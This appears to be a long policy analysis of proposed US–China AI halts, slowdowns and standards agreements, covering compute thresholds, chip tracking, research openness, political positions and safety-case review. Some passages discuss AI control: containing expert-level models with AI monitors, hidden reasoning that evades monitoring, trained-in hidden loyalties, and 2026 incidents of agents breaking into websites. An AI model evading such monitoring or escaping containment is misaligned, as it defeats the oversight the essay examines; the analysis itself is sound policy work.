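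Two longer proposals try to fill in those details, though neither government is close to adopting them. Scher and colleagues concede that in mid-2025 neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough to agree to a halt. The drafts make more sense as preparation for a crisis. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) recommends "off-the-shelf" treaty frameworks, with red lines already agreed, that governments could adopt quickly in a crisis. Under MIRI's earlier research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), countries would first build an "off switch", meaning the ability to monitor and restrict dangerous AI work, and might later use it for a halt.

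### The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues

Several articles in the November 2025 draft are modelled on nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. Parties promise not to build superintelligence or permit work that materially advances towards it. Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors could not safely test for that capability, so the working rules mostly cover things they can count, such as chips and arithmetic operations.

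The US and China would lead a coalition open to all countries and would be the first two members of its Executive Council. The council would decide by consensus, and each member could veto decisions by the technical body that coordinates inspections. In an emergency, the head of that body could change a limit at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. Neither country could loosen the limits without the other, which protects the halt, but either could block a tightening that better algorithms had made necessary.

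The limits on training depend on the size of the run:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval |
| From 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | The developer's government reports the code and data in advance; American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve in writing; the developer may use only methods on an approved list |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned, apart from exemptions for uses such as medical technology |
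| Further training of a model that predates the agreement | Banned above 10^23 FLOP |

These limits are stricter than a freeze. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 existing models had exceeded 10^24 FLOP. People could keep using those models but could not train new ones with that much compute. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a dangerous model, and because developers keep learning to do more with the same compute.

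The rules on chips make the training limits enforceable. Any cluster more powerful than sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility open to inspectors. Governments would have 120 days to find and move these clusters, and would update their registers at least every 90 days. Sixteen H100s at full speed perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second, so they need roughly a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and about two years to reach 10^24. Someone with a small hidden cluster could therefore break the ban, but only slowly. Inspectors would still have to work out what the chips in declared facilities were doing, which is harder than counting them.

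The most controversial clause restricts research. By one estimate that Scher and colleagues use, the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a permitted run of 10^24 FLOP five years from now would match one of about 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP today, a factor of 243. Progress also comes in jumps. The same researchers estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

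Scher and colleagues would therefore ban research that makes general AI more capable or helps people defeat the inspections. They say restricting research is normally a bad idea, but see no alternative here. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such work, few enough that governments could check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence.

Countries outside the coalition would lose access to AI chips and the equipment to make them. Anyone caught working towards superintelligence would first face diplomatic pressure and sanctions. Members could then disrupt the project by other means, presumably including sabotage or military force.

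The draft's admitted drawbacks are large. People would forgo the benefits of better AI, companies and financial markets would lose money, and inspections could leak secrets. Governments could abuse the power to monitor computing and track researchers, although Scher and colleagues think a race is worse in this respect because it could leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology. The US would also give up its technological lead, which is probably the hardest drawback for Washington to accept, since a halt hurts the leading country more than the one behind.

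The halt would last until the danger had passed. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for ending it: years of success in solving alignment problems, agreement among experts that the methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a single development project that the whole world can monitor. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might be too short, so governments should prepare for a halt lasting decades. They also offer a staged version that starts with confidence-building and transparency between governments, much as supporters of standards would.

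### "AI 2040: Plan A"

The AI Futures Project is a nonprofit led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, described a race that ends badly. In July 2026 it published *AI 2040*, a scenario of what it thinks should happen, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) sums up the prescription as "slow everything down", and "slowdown" describes most of the plan more accurately than "halt".

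*Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a contributor to the scenario, explains that in the story America makes only good decisions, while other countries follow their own interests and cheat when they would benefit. The story can show how a deal might work, but it isn't evidence that an American president would propose one. More effort went into making China's agreement believable. In the story, Beijing shares America's fears and would gain from an enforced tie because it is losing the race.

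The main steps are these:

- **2029:** the two governments make the deal and stop large-scale AI research for about six months.
- **2030 to 2035:** training resumes in audited data centres, under a limit on capability that both countries raise together.
- **2035:** they pause when AI reaches roughly the level of the best human experts.
- **2040:** they are confident enough in alignment to go on to superintelligence.

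In the scenario, several alarming models have convinced Washington by the late 2020s that it cannot control events while the race continues.

The two countries then take joint control of the supply of new chips and use customer records and the power consumption of large data centres to look for existing ones. The project estimates that they could find 98.5 per cent of these. The chips they find go to licensed sites, where each government can audit the other's companies. In the worst case, a government has hidden the remaining 1.5 per cent for a secret military programme, and the project calculates that this government would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. This is one reason the plan does not last longer.

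The scenario includes a threat as well as inspection. If the deal broke down, each side could destroy the other's newest computers, provided it was willing to lose its own. The project calls this mutually assured compute destruction.

Kokotajlo told Semafor that his group are "not exactly de-growthers", and in their scenario the economy keeps growing under the deal. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of his interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, describes an economy that roughly doubles every year, with only 8 per cent of Americans doing paid work by the mid-2030s. The American government pays every citizen a dividend that reaches the equivalent of $1.6 million a year by 2035. These figures depend on predictions about AI that many economists would dispute, but the deal's mechanisms don't depend on the figures being right.

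The pause in 2035 depends on a safety case for expert-level systems, not for superintelligence. Without claiming that these systems have good goals, developers would argue that they cannot escape, because they run in guarded data centres where other AIs watch them and humans investigate anything suspicious. The two countries would use the systems to work on alignment, and would build superintelligence only when they were confident in the results.

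| | Scher and colleagues | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| What stops | Training above 10^24 FLOP; research that makes general AI more capable | All large-scale AI research for a few months; later, anything above the shared ceiling |
| When | As soon as the agreement takes effect | 2029, and again in 2035 |
| For how long | Possibly decades | About six months, then about five years |
| Who inspects | American and Chinese inspectors, with a joint technical body | American and Chinese auditors; the public can also examine the research |
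| What happens to chips | Factories keep producing, under tracking | Production grows, under tracking |
| What ends the halt | A strong record in alignment research, expert agreement and controls on misuse | High confidence in alignment, which the scenario places in 2040 |

Between 2030 and 2035, Plan A looks more like a strict standards agreement than an AI halt, because developers keep making frontier AI more capable and officials keep deciding whether the next step is safe enough. The argument that supporters of a halt make against standards therefore applies to Plan A too. American and Chinese officials would still have to tell good safety cases from bad ones while their economies profited from going ahead. The writers answer that a shared ceiling removes much of the reason to hurry, because neither country gains a lead by approving a weak case. That should help with rivalry between the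 governments, but it does less about companies that want to sell a better product.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical response, argues that Plan A has no decision procedures. The plan explains in detail how governments would see what every chip was doing, but gives much less detail on how they would settle a disagreement over what to allow. Suppose that in 2033 American officials think a new training method is safe and Chinese officials do not. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, China could veto the method. Plan A's scenario depends on the two governments agreeing, year after year, on questions that split experts today.

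### Plan S, and limiting compute instead

The AI Futures Project also describes a longer shutdown called Plan S. The two countries would ban AI research that needs large amounts of compute, and enforce the ban through declarations of compute and physical inspections. Inspectors would not need to see anyone's algorithms, because nobody would be developing new ones at scale. The *AI 2040 transparency plan*, a supplement to the scenario, likens Plan S to MIRI's proposal. One of the project's writers favours a version with a halt of at least three to five years, followed by much slower AI progress than in Plan A.

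Some supporters of a slowdown prefer Plan S because its rule is simple: train no new AI until there is a very strong consensus that it is a good idea. Officials would not have to judge one safety case after another. A stop of several years would also break the companies' momentum and get people used to treating each new model as a dangerous undertaking, while a six-month stop in 2029 might not. One supporter cites human cloning and, with reservations, nuclear power as evidence that countries can hold back a technology. Neither is a close match for AI. No government expected cloning, for instance, to decide which country would be stronger.

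The case for Plan A over Plan S rests mostly on how long a deal can survive. The writer who described the three-to-five-year version puts the chance that a deal dissolves or stops working properly within five years at 35 to 40 per cent. If a deal failed after three years of Plan A, the two countries would already have had help from better AI on alignment research. Three years of Plan S would have given them the same amount of time but less progress on alignment. He accepts that Plan S is harder to mess up at the start, because under Plan A the ceiling could be raised too fast.

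Another variant restricts the supply of compute but not work on algorithms. Governments would prevent companies from building most of the data centres that Plan A allows, and expect research to slow because experiments need chips. A contributor to the project thinks that in many circumstances this alone would gain 15 to 30 years. That is plausible only if scarce compute greatly slows the discovery of better methods. If the compute needed for a given ability kept falling by a factor of three a year, each chip could achieve about 14 million times as much after 15 years. One participant in the debate roughly estimates that about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on large-scale compute, which would support the variant.

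A more drastic version would dismantle the supply of AI chips by destroying many existing chips, the factories that make them and the equipment inside. Rebuilding might take a country a decade or more, which would give others plenty of time to respond to a breakout. Scher and colleagues considered something similar but chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using today's AI. One of Plan A's writers thinks dismantling might be as good as Plan A or better, but sees a risk that a secret project with 100,000 chips could be enough to win if everyone else had given up theirs. The same project would gain little while both countries had far more compute in the open.

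### Should the research be public or restricted?

Supporters of a slowdown disagree most sharply about whether to restrict AI research or publish it. Scher and colleagues would restrict research into better AI algorithms. The AI Futures Project proposes what it calls total research transparency. It would publish almost all of this research, including code, experiments and training runs, and keep secret mainly the weights, some of the training data and a little other sensitive information.

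The supplement on transparency compares this with two arrangements that are more secretive and would let development continue. The table's last column gives the project's very rough guess at how much algorithmic progress would leak.

| Arrangement | Who sees the research | Share that leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Everyone | About 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Researchers and auditors inside a secure site; the public gets edited reports | About 47% |
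| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors who stay on the site and cannot communicate with the outside | About 14% |

The figure for full openness is below 100 per cent because some progress consists of large datasets that are hard to copy. The figure for filtered transparency is high because people can memorise an algorithm and reproduce it elsewhere. If these figures are roughly right, filtered transparency gives up most of the public scrutiny but protects only about half of the secrets.

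The project's main reason for openness is better judgement. When research is secret, the officials who assess a safety case depend on experts from the companies they regulate. Publishing the research lets academics and rival companies look for mistakes. Openness would also reduce the reward for dangerous shortcuts. AI companies can often monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes out before it answers. A company might gain an advantage from a design that reasons in a form nobody can read, but competitors would gain it too if the company had to publish the design at once. Openness would also make it harder for a company or government to train a hidden loyalty into a model, because the training would be on public record.

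Keeping the weights secret while publishing everything else would be difficult. Under the plan, a research data centre could send out no more than about one megabyte per second, and a public database would hold a copy of everything it sent. *Introducing Plan A* claims that stealing a model over such a network would take decades. But a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which could be sent in about twelve days at that rate. The claim is true only for models hundreds of times larger. For smaller models, security would depend on someone noticing the theft in the public copy.

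Critics who want research restricted think the plan publishes exactly what a secret project needs. A small group might discover a learning method so efficient that a modest computer could train a dangerous system, and once the method was published, tens of thousands of people could use it. New techniques might also make existing models with public weights much more dangerous. Governments could open up secret research later, but they could not undo publication. The critics also doubt that sharing would discourage discovery, because Google researchers published the transformer freely and it started a race.

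Supporters reply that most algorithmic progress seems to need large-scale compute, which the two governments would control. The governments would also limit algorithmic progress directly and let most improvement come from bigger training runs, whose size is easier to monitor. *Our response to Seb Krier on Plan A* favours market methods such as tradable permits where possible, but admits that limits on algorithms are harder to design that way. Such limits could also be miserable to enforce. One sceptic imagines an Indian company publishing a dataset that supposedly just makes its AI more pleasant to use. Academics then notice that the model also seems cleverer, though no standard test shows it. An official would have to decide whether the company had broken the rules.

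The project expects leading AI companies and much of the US executive branch to dislike openness, since companies would be helping their competitors catch up and Washington would be giving a rival information to use against it. This seems right. The Trump administration keeps even the terms of its licensing system for frontier models secret, so it seems very unlikely to publish the algorithms behind them for Beijing to read. Restricting research would also be difficult, because governments would have to police what scientists study and tell one another. But American and Chinese officials already know how to keep secrets, and neither government has ever run an open research programme on a technology it considered decisive.

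### If a halt collapses

A failed halt could leave both countries worse off than if they had never signed one. If factories keep making chips and researchers keep having ideas during the halt, each side could restart with more compute and better methods than it had when it stopped. Each would know this about the other, so both would have a reason to restart early at the first sign of trouble. Scher and colleagues recognise this danger and expect that leaders may one day have to weigh the risk of a secret project abroad against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

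Past arms control agreements give some reason for concern. *Introducing Plan A* notes that the US–Russian treaties limiting long-range nuclear weapons held for a few decades, until Russia suspended the last of them in 2023 and it expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years before the US left it.

Scher and colleagues would reduce the build-up by restricting research as well as training, so fewer new methods would be available when the halt ended. But they would not stop chip production, and a government that left the agreement could seize every monitored chip on its territory. Plan A addresses this risk with a threat to destroy the newest computers. A country that broke the deal might lose much of the compute it hoped to race with, but only if the other side were willing to carry out the threat and accept the same loss.

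Supporters of Plan S add that Plan A would bring both countries closer to the danger before any collapse. If the deal failed in 2036, the two governments would have AI that matched the best human experts and could do research on its own successors, so superintelligence might be a short step away. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a collapse in the same year would leave them with models not much better than those they had when they signed, and developers would need new training runs and new research to get close to superintelligence. Plan A's supporters reply that by 2036 their expert-level systems would have been working on alignment for about a year, after several years of help from weaker ones. Whether that would make up for the shorter distance depends on how much alignment research AI can do, and some researchers who favour a long halt think AI is worst at the parts that matter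 most.

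## The case against binding limits of either kind

Scher et al. and the AI Futures Project write for governments that want a halt. So far neither the US nor the Chinese government wants one, and both are wary of binding standards too. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay urging developers to slow the pace at which they make models more capable. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the idea. Trump responded on 13 September, and China's Foreign Ministry responded on 14 and 15 September.

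### What American officials say

In Ireland, Trump conceded that the US could have guardrails, but said negative forces were promoting scenarios that would never happen. He also repeated that whoever wins at AI wins overall, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国外交部：散播AI威胁叙事不符合任何一方利益*.

Bessent put the strategic argument more bluntly that month. NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'* quotes him as saying, "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause." On 8 September he told an audience in Washington that if China pulled away, "nothing else would matter". The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race* suggests that he was addressing Americans who object to data centres near their homes. His remark about pausing deals with a pause by both countries only by predicting that China would refuse, and he was not responding to an offer from Beijing.

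Bessent also thinks the talks with China work because America leads, which gives Beijing a reason to listen. Trump draws nearly the opposite conclusion. In late September he put the lead at a year or more and told reporters that "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other", CBS News reported. He may have meant models and research rather than safety tests, since his administration had just agreed to exchange views on risks. But a standards agreement would require the US to tell China a good deal about how it tests models, and Trump seems inclined to share as little as possible.

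His remarks in November are harder to reconcile. He told CBS's *60 Minutes* "I don't mind guardrails", but refused to put the US in "a deep second position" behind China, according to *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026). Eleven days after the broadcast, he told the APEC leaders in Shenzhen that the US opposes "any form of globalist regulation", according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. Back in Washington the next day, he worried aloud that the technology "may be too super" and announced the joint guardrails with Xi. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) reports that he did not say what they would be or when the two sides would negotiate them.

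These statements are compatible if "globalist" means an international body with power over American companies. Trump seems to require that no rule cause the US to lose its lead. A standards agreement could meet that requirement if it burdened Chinese developers equally. Persuading him to accept a halt would be much harder, because he would have to stop trying to extend the lead.

Trump also told CBS, wrongly, that China has no guardrails at all. Chinese regulators already make companies register and test their models. If he believes only Americans would follow rules, he will see any rule as a handicap.

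### What Chinese officials say

The Foreign Ministry's first response, on 14 September, was brief. According to Xinhua's Chinese text, spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that AI concerns the well-being of all humanity and that everyone should help make it open, inclusive and beneficial. He added that spreading "threat narratives" and pursuing confrontation would only disrupt global governance.

The next day, a reporter asked him to elaborate and to say how China assesses the risk that AI could help someone make biological weapons. According to Yicai's *如何评估人工智能可能被用于制造生物武器等风险？外交部回应* (2026), he replied that the faster AI advances, the more promptly governments must improve their measures against losing control of it. He added that China gives equal weight to development and security, and wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI. He did not say how China assesses the biological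 risk.

Guo never explicitly refused to slow down, but he didn't accept the idea either. Vedomosti's *Китай отверг призывы американских разработчиков замедлить развитие ИИ* (2026), a Russian report relaying Bloomberg, describes the first response as a rejection. According to Bloomberg, Beijing responded this way because it sees AI as a source of growth and fears that Washington will use safety to justify new restrictions on Chinese developers.

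Amodei's essay gave Beijing some reason for this fear, because it made a slowdown by the US and its allies conditional on widening their lead over China. Lianhe Zaobao's *中国回应AI“放缓论”倡多边主义 学者指中美AI合作需剥离战略竞争* lists his proposals. The US would ban sales of powerful chips and chip-making equipment to China and crack down on smuggling. It would also stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in foreign data centres and from using distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Amodei expected these measures to widen the American lead significantly within three to five years, and he wanted the two countries to discuss safety. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the idea of a slowdown a "Cold War script". Guo was therefore responding to a plan that would hold China back, and it is still unknown how Beijing would respond to an offer of equal restraint.

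Xi's preferred phrase is that AI should remain under human control, and Xinhua's Chinese readout of the Shenzhen meeting repeats it. In the summer he called for laws, technical monitoring, and early warning and emergency response systems. A government that calls for human control could sign a standards agreement or even a halt, but it could also develop AI as fast as possible, as long as its officials believed they were in control.

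Beijing is more definite about its right to develop. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative declares that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI. In June 2026 another spokesperson, Mao Ning, said that AI is "not the exclusive domain of major countries", according to Xinhua's *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation* (2026). A halt that left American models permanently ahead would be hard to reconcile with this principle. Common standards would be easier to reconcile with it, unless negotiators set them at a level that only American companies could meet.

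### The rival would cheat

Opponents of binding limits argue that the honest party to any agreement would lose because the other side would keep working in secret. McGuire, probably the best-informed of these opponents, doubts that anyone could verify a deal or deter Beijing from breaking it.

On 8 September the FBI and two other US agencies added to the evidence, saying that Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and other Chinese companies had extracted billions of tokens (small units of text or other data) from American models since at least late 2024, and that the Chinese government may have known. Bessent told a House committee that distillation is "a polite scientific word for steal", according to Yeni Safak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*.

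If the accusation is true, the companies broke rules that American developers had set for their users. That is a bad sign, but it isn't the same as China's government breaking an agreement it had signed. The 2015 hacking pledge is a closer example, and it lasted two or three years at best. Beijing also has grounds for distrust, since the US left the Iran nuclear deal while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying.

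Sun Chenghao, the Tsinghua researcher, offers the best reply. He told Lianhe Zaobao that the two countries could begin with risks that are limited, verifiable and unwelcome to both. Each would need to trust its own ability to notice cheating in time, but not the other's character. The distillation case suggests how much the timing matters. American agencies found the activity and estimated its size, but they made this accusation nearly two years after the date they give for its start. A delay that long might be tolerable if a Chinese company had skipped a safety test, but during a halt it could give a secret project enough time to succeed.

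### Limits would delay economic and medical gains

Trump told the APEC leaders that the technology is "almost completely good". Amodei made the fullest case for its possible benefits in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, where he argued that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five or ten. If he is right, even a short delay would mean that many people die who could have been saved. Yet he now wants to slow down, so he evidently thinks some delay is worth it.

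Whether a halt saves lives overall depends on how many deaths better AI would prevent and how much the halt reduces the chance of human extinction. About 60 million people die each year. If better AI would prevent one death in a hundred, and a halt delays this benefit by five years, then as a rough estimate the delay leads to three million deaths. With about eight billion people alive, the halt still saves more lives than are lost to the delay, on average, if it reduces the chance of extinction by more than about 0.04 percentage points. If the AI would prevent half of all deaths, the same delay leads to 150 million deaths, and the halt has to reduce the chance of extinction by nearly two points.

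Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10 per cent, and thinks a halt would remove a good part of it, should accept the delay on either assumption. But someone who puts the risk at 0.1 per cent should reject the delay if the medical gains would be close to what Amodei hopes. This calculation leaves out future generations, which would favour a halt, and the chance that a halt fails, which would count against it. It also leaves out the economic losses from slower growth, which would be more than an inconvenience, especially for poorer countries.

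Supporters of limits can point to the risk, but they can also design limits that give up fewer of AI's benefits. The draft by Scher and colleagues would let people go on using existing models and would exempt some medical systems from the ban on large training runs. That would protect specialised tools, such as a model that predicts the shapes of proteins. But it would do little for Amodei's vision, which depends on general systems that can plan and carry out research themselves. This argument is much weaker against a standards agreement, because if a model passed a three-month review, patients would wait three months for it.

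### The danger is overstated

Trump has made the crudest version of this argument. Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'* reports that in September he telephoned Jensen Huang, then the head of Nvidia, who was on stage at a conference, and told him over the speakerphone that "the whole thing is a hoax". In November a *60 Minutes* interviewer reminded him that some industry leaders see a 10 per cent chance that AI destroys humanity. Trump replied that the risk was less real than people say and that the Justice Department could manage it, according to Lautier's *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA*.

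The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a much better case in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish what a model can do from the effects it has in the world. Hospitals, banks and armies adopt new tools slowly, partly for safety reasons, and this gives people time to find and fix problems. Companies can also limit a model's access, monitor it and defend the systems it might attack, so safety doesn't depend on the model having perfect goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather strengthen those defences than restrict who may build AI. If they are right, a halt would impose large costs to prevent harm that ordinary precautions would probably prevent anyway.

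The incidents of 2026 count against part of this argument. OpenAI's agents broke into outside websites, including an Australian government portal, and other developers reported similar events. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested, so slow adoption by customers gave no protection. But people noticed these incidents and stopped them, and none was a catastrophe, which is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. It is unclear whether the same defences would hold against much more capable systems. In a 22 November essay quoted by VOA, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, found it "hard to imagine" people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are.

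A sceptic can oppose a halt and still accept standards without contradiction. If models are as safe as Trump believes, they should pass a fair review, which would give the public better evidence of their safety than his word.

### The rules would favour big companies or a foreign power

US Treasury Secretary Bessent warned the House committee against "regulatory capture", in which large companies shape the rules to keep out competitors. A safety case has a largely fixed cost, so it takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. For example, a hypothetical $20 million safety case would take 0.1% of revenue at a company that brings in $20 billion, but half at a start-up that brings in $40 million. Bessent wants more open models instead, and safety cases are hardest to write for those models. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, similarly accused Amodei of using the public interest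 as a cover for protecting his company's position.

Exempting small models would help some newcomers. The draft by Scher and colleagues, for instance, would require no approval for training runs below 10^22 FLOP. But an exemption wouldn't help newcomers who want to compete at the frontier, the ones incumbents fear. A halt would be worse for them, since no newcomer could overtake the companies that were ahead when it began.

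Both governments also fear being governed from abroad. Xi has proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization to set rules, and Chinese officials have suggested basing it in Shanghai, according to Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*. Washington has rejected regulation by international bodies altogether. Beijing fears rules written by Americans. Sun told Lianhe Zaobao that the dispute is partly over who defines safety, not over whether to have it. Victor Gao of the Centre for China and Globalisation, a think tank, says China "will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance".

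Matching standards would partly address both fears, because each government would write and enforce its own rules. They would still leave out everyone else. Guo said in September that a few countries or companies cannot produce an effective solution on their own, and Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, called the lack of global governance an "enormous risk" at the Shenzhen summit. Beijing has joined a two-country dialogue anyway, so it doesn't seem to treat its preference for the United Nations as a condition. A halt is harder to reconcile with national control, since existing drafts of one rely on foreign inspectors.

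### What it would take to bind the United States

Even a president who rejected all four arguments would face legal obstacles. He could choose between three forms of agreement:

| Form | Who must approve it | How easily a later president could leave |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two-thirds of the senators voting | Politically costly, though presidents have left treaties without asking the Senate |
| Agreement approved by Congress | A majority in each chamber, and the president | The president could probably withdraw, but any law that Congress had passed to enforce the agreement would remain |
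| Executive agreement | The president alone | At once |

A treaty needs 67 votes if all 100 senators vote. Arms control treaties have sometimes passed, as in 2010, when the Senate approved a nuclear treaty with Russia by 71 votes to 26. In 1999 it rejected the treaty banning nuclear tests, with only 48 votes in favour. Approval by both chambers is easier and has a good precedent in the 1972 agreement that froze the numbers of American and Soviet missile launchers.

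Democrats won both chambers on 3 November 2026, and the new Congress meets in January. Their victory makes AI legislation more likely, and Trump has said he would work with them on safeguards. But they are far short of the 67 Senate votes needed to approve a treaty, and only the president can submit one. Many Democrats are also tougher on China than Trump. After the September summit, they warned him against loosening the chip controls, according to DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?*. A Democratic Congress could therefore favour strict rules for American developers but distrust a deal with Beijing.

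An executive agreement would be quickest, but it would bind the US securely only until January 2029, when Trump's term ends. Under a shared halt, China would have to stop a programme worth hundreds of billions of dollars in return for a promise that might last two years. This is less of a problem for a standards agreement, because a country that had adopted sensible tests could keep them if the other side left.

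Signing an agreement also wouldn't by itself give the president the power to stop a private company from training a model. He would need an act of Congress or a broad reading of existing law, and companies could challenge him in court. Yeni Safak's *Trump defends US AI guardrails, cites Anthropic blacklist* reports that Trump cited his ban on government work with Anthropic as proof that he can act fast, although a federal judge had already ruled the ban illegal.

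For now, his administration relies on voluntary promises. On 3 December it met six companies that had signed its AI accord. They agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Companies can make or abandon such promises without a vote in Congress.

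### Who could commit China

Trump told Fox News that "President Xi is the guardrail," and said on *60 Minutes* that whatever Xi says is law. This is close to the truth about who could approve a deal. Xi leads the Communist Party and chairs the Central Military Commission, the only body that could commit the armed forces to stop an AI project. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress formally ratifies treaties and would almost certainly approve one he wanted.

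Carrying out a deal would involve many more people. The Foreign Ministry has a coordinator for AI affairs, Sun Xiaobo (Sun, 2026, *Remarks by Sun Xiaobo*), but the ministry doesn't run data centres. The Cyberspace Administration issues the country's framework on AI safety. The National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, also has a role, and its deputy head answered a question about AI governance at a news conference with the foreign minister in June (Zhao, 2026, *China welcomes wider participation in global AI cooperation body*). Provincial governments want investment and could be slow to close anything. When Xi met Trump in Shenzhen, Xinhua's list of officials beside him included Foreign Minister Wang Yi and He Lifeng, the vice-premier who handles trade talks, but no minister for science or industry. This would make sense if Beijing still treats AI mainly as part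 of its wider relationship with the United States.

Xi could put a promise into effect much faster than Trump could, but no Chinese court or legislature would stop Xi from reversing it. Beijing, in turn, has trouble reading Washington, where Bessent and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, disagree openly about chip sales. The economist Guo Shan said in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* that Chinese officials "don't really know who they can talk to".

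### Pressure for a slowdown

American politicians now hear calls for limits from several groups. "Pacing the Frontier", a letter on automated research, came from AI employees, and Amodei's essay brought in the heads of the largest companies. The Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari reposted Wang's essay with a call to "pause advanced AI development with urgency" and ban superintelligence, adding that this couldn't wait until 2027. At the midterms, voters from both parties showed that they oppose the unlimited growth of data centres.

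The employees, Amodei, Ansari and opponents of data centres could all support a domestic law that slowed American companies, but disagree about whether to sign anything with Xi. The employees come closest to favouring a deal with China, because pacing research would be more attractive if Chinese companies did it too. Amodei wants to slow down from a stronger position and would tighten the controls that Beijing most resents. Ansari's post is about American developers, and opponents of data centres often worry about noise and pollution.

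If Congress did pass such a law, Washington would have something to offer Beijing and could test Bessent's claim that China won't pause. Analysts are not optimistic. Guo Shan told CNA that safety talks had probably become less likely after allegations that Nvidia chips had illicitly reached China. William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects more retaliation from both sides once the new Congress meets. One likely cause is a bill to restrict sales of chip-making equipment, which Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit expects Beijing to treat as a red line.

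## Whether the two governments would accept independent review of safety cases

Under a standards agreement, someone outside the company would have to be able to find a safety case inadequate, and a government would have to act on that finding. Both countries already have people who do part of this work at home. It is much less clear whether either government would rely on the other's reviewers, and a lot depends on what those reviewers could see.

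### A review, from submission to failure

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) has published a blueprint for an American law, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, that covers most of the steps. Congress has not adopted the plan. The law would apply only to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with at least 10^26 FLOP and that spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

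Each of these developers would submit a safety framework explaining how it tests for five kinds of danger: chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons; hacking; automated AI research; large-scale manipulation; and loss of control. The developer would have to explain why its tests are good enough, which results would require it to respond, and when it would notify the government. It would then use a safety case to argue that a specific model is safe. The rules would also cover models that a company uses only internally, since a model can be dangerous before its public release.

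What reviewers can check depends on the access they get:

| Access | What a reviewer could check |
|---|---|
| Published documents only | Whether the argument hangs together |
| Answers to set questions, or permission to run tests | How the model does on tests that the reviewer chose |
| An employee's view of company systems | Training records, failed tests and past incidents |
| A desk inside the company | Whether staff do what the records suggest |
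| Direct measurement of computing | How much compute goes to research, training and customers |

*How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 proposal from the AI Futures Project, says that METR, an American nonprofit that tests frontier models, has been able to see close to what an employee sees at Anthropic.

Reviewers would try to reproduce the developer's results and look for tests it had left out. The invented company paid forty specialists to try to get past its filter. If all forty failed, the true success rate for people like them could still be as high as 7 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence), so a reviewer might ask for several hundred attempts. Reviewers could also read the logs to see whether the company had dropped an earlier round in which somebody succeeded. ARI wants reviewers to test the model to find out what it can do, and to examine the company to find out whether it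 ran the tests it promised.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, grade audits by how much the auditor must take on trust. Auditors at the lowest of their four levels, which they consider the best of current practice, rely heavily on what the company tells them, while auditors at the highest level could rule out significant deception. The top two levels aren't feasible yet, so a reviewer who approves a safety case today is partly trusting the developer. Brundage and colleagues also propose preventing companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor and requiring people to wait before moving between an auditor and a developer.

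Under ARI's plan, private reviewers might eventually check whether a company follows its framework, but only the government could judge whether the framework is good enough or impose a penalty. If a developer and the government disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, the developer would stop work on the model until they settled it. In an emergency, senior officials could immediately halt development or recall a model, but their order would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it.

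A recall only works if the model has stayed on the company's servers, so it would not work for the many Chinese models whose weights are public. For open-weight models, the review would have to finish before release, and the company would have to keep the weights private if the safety case failed.

### A cap on the risk of takeover

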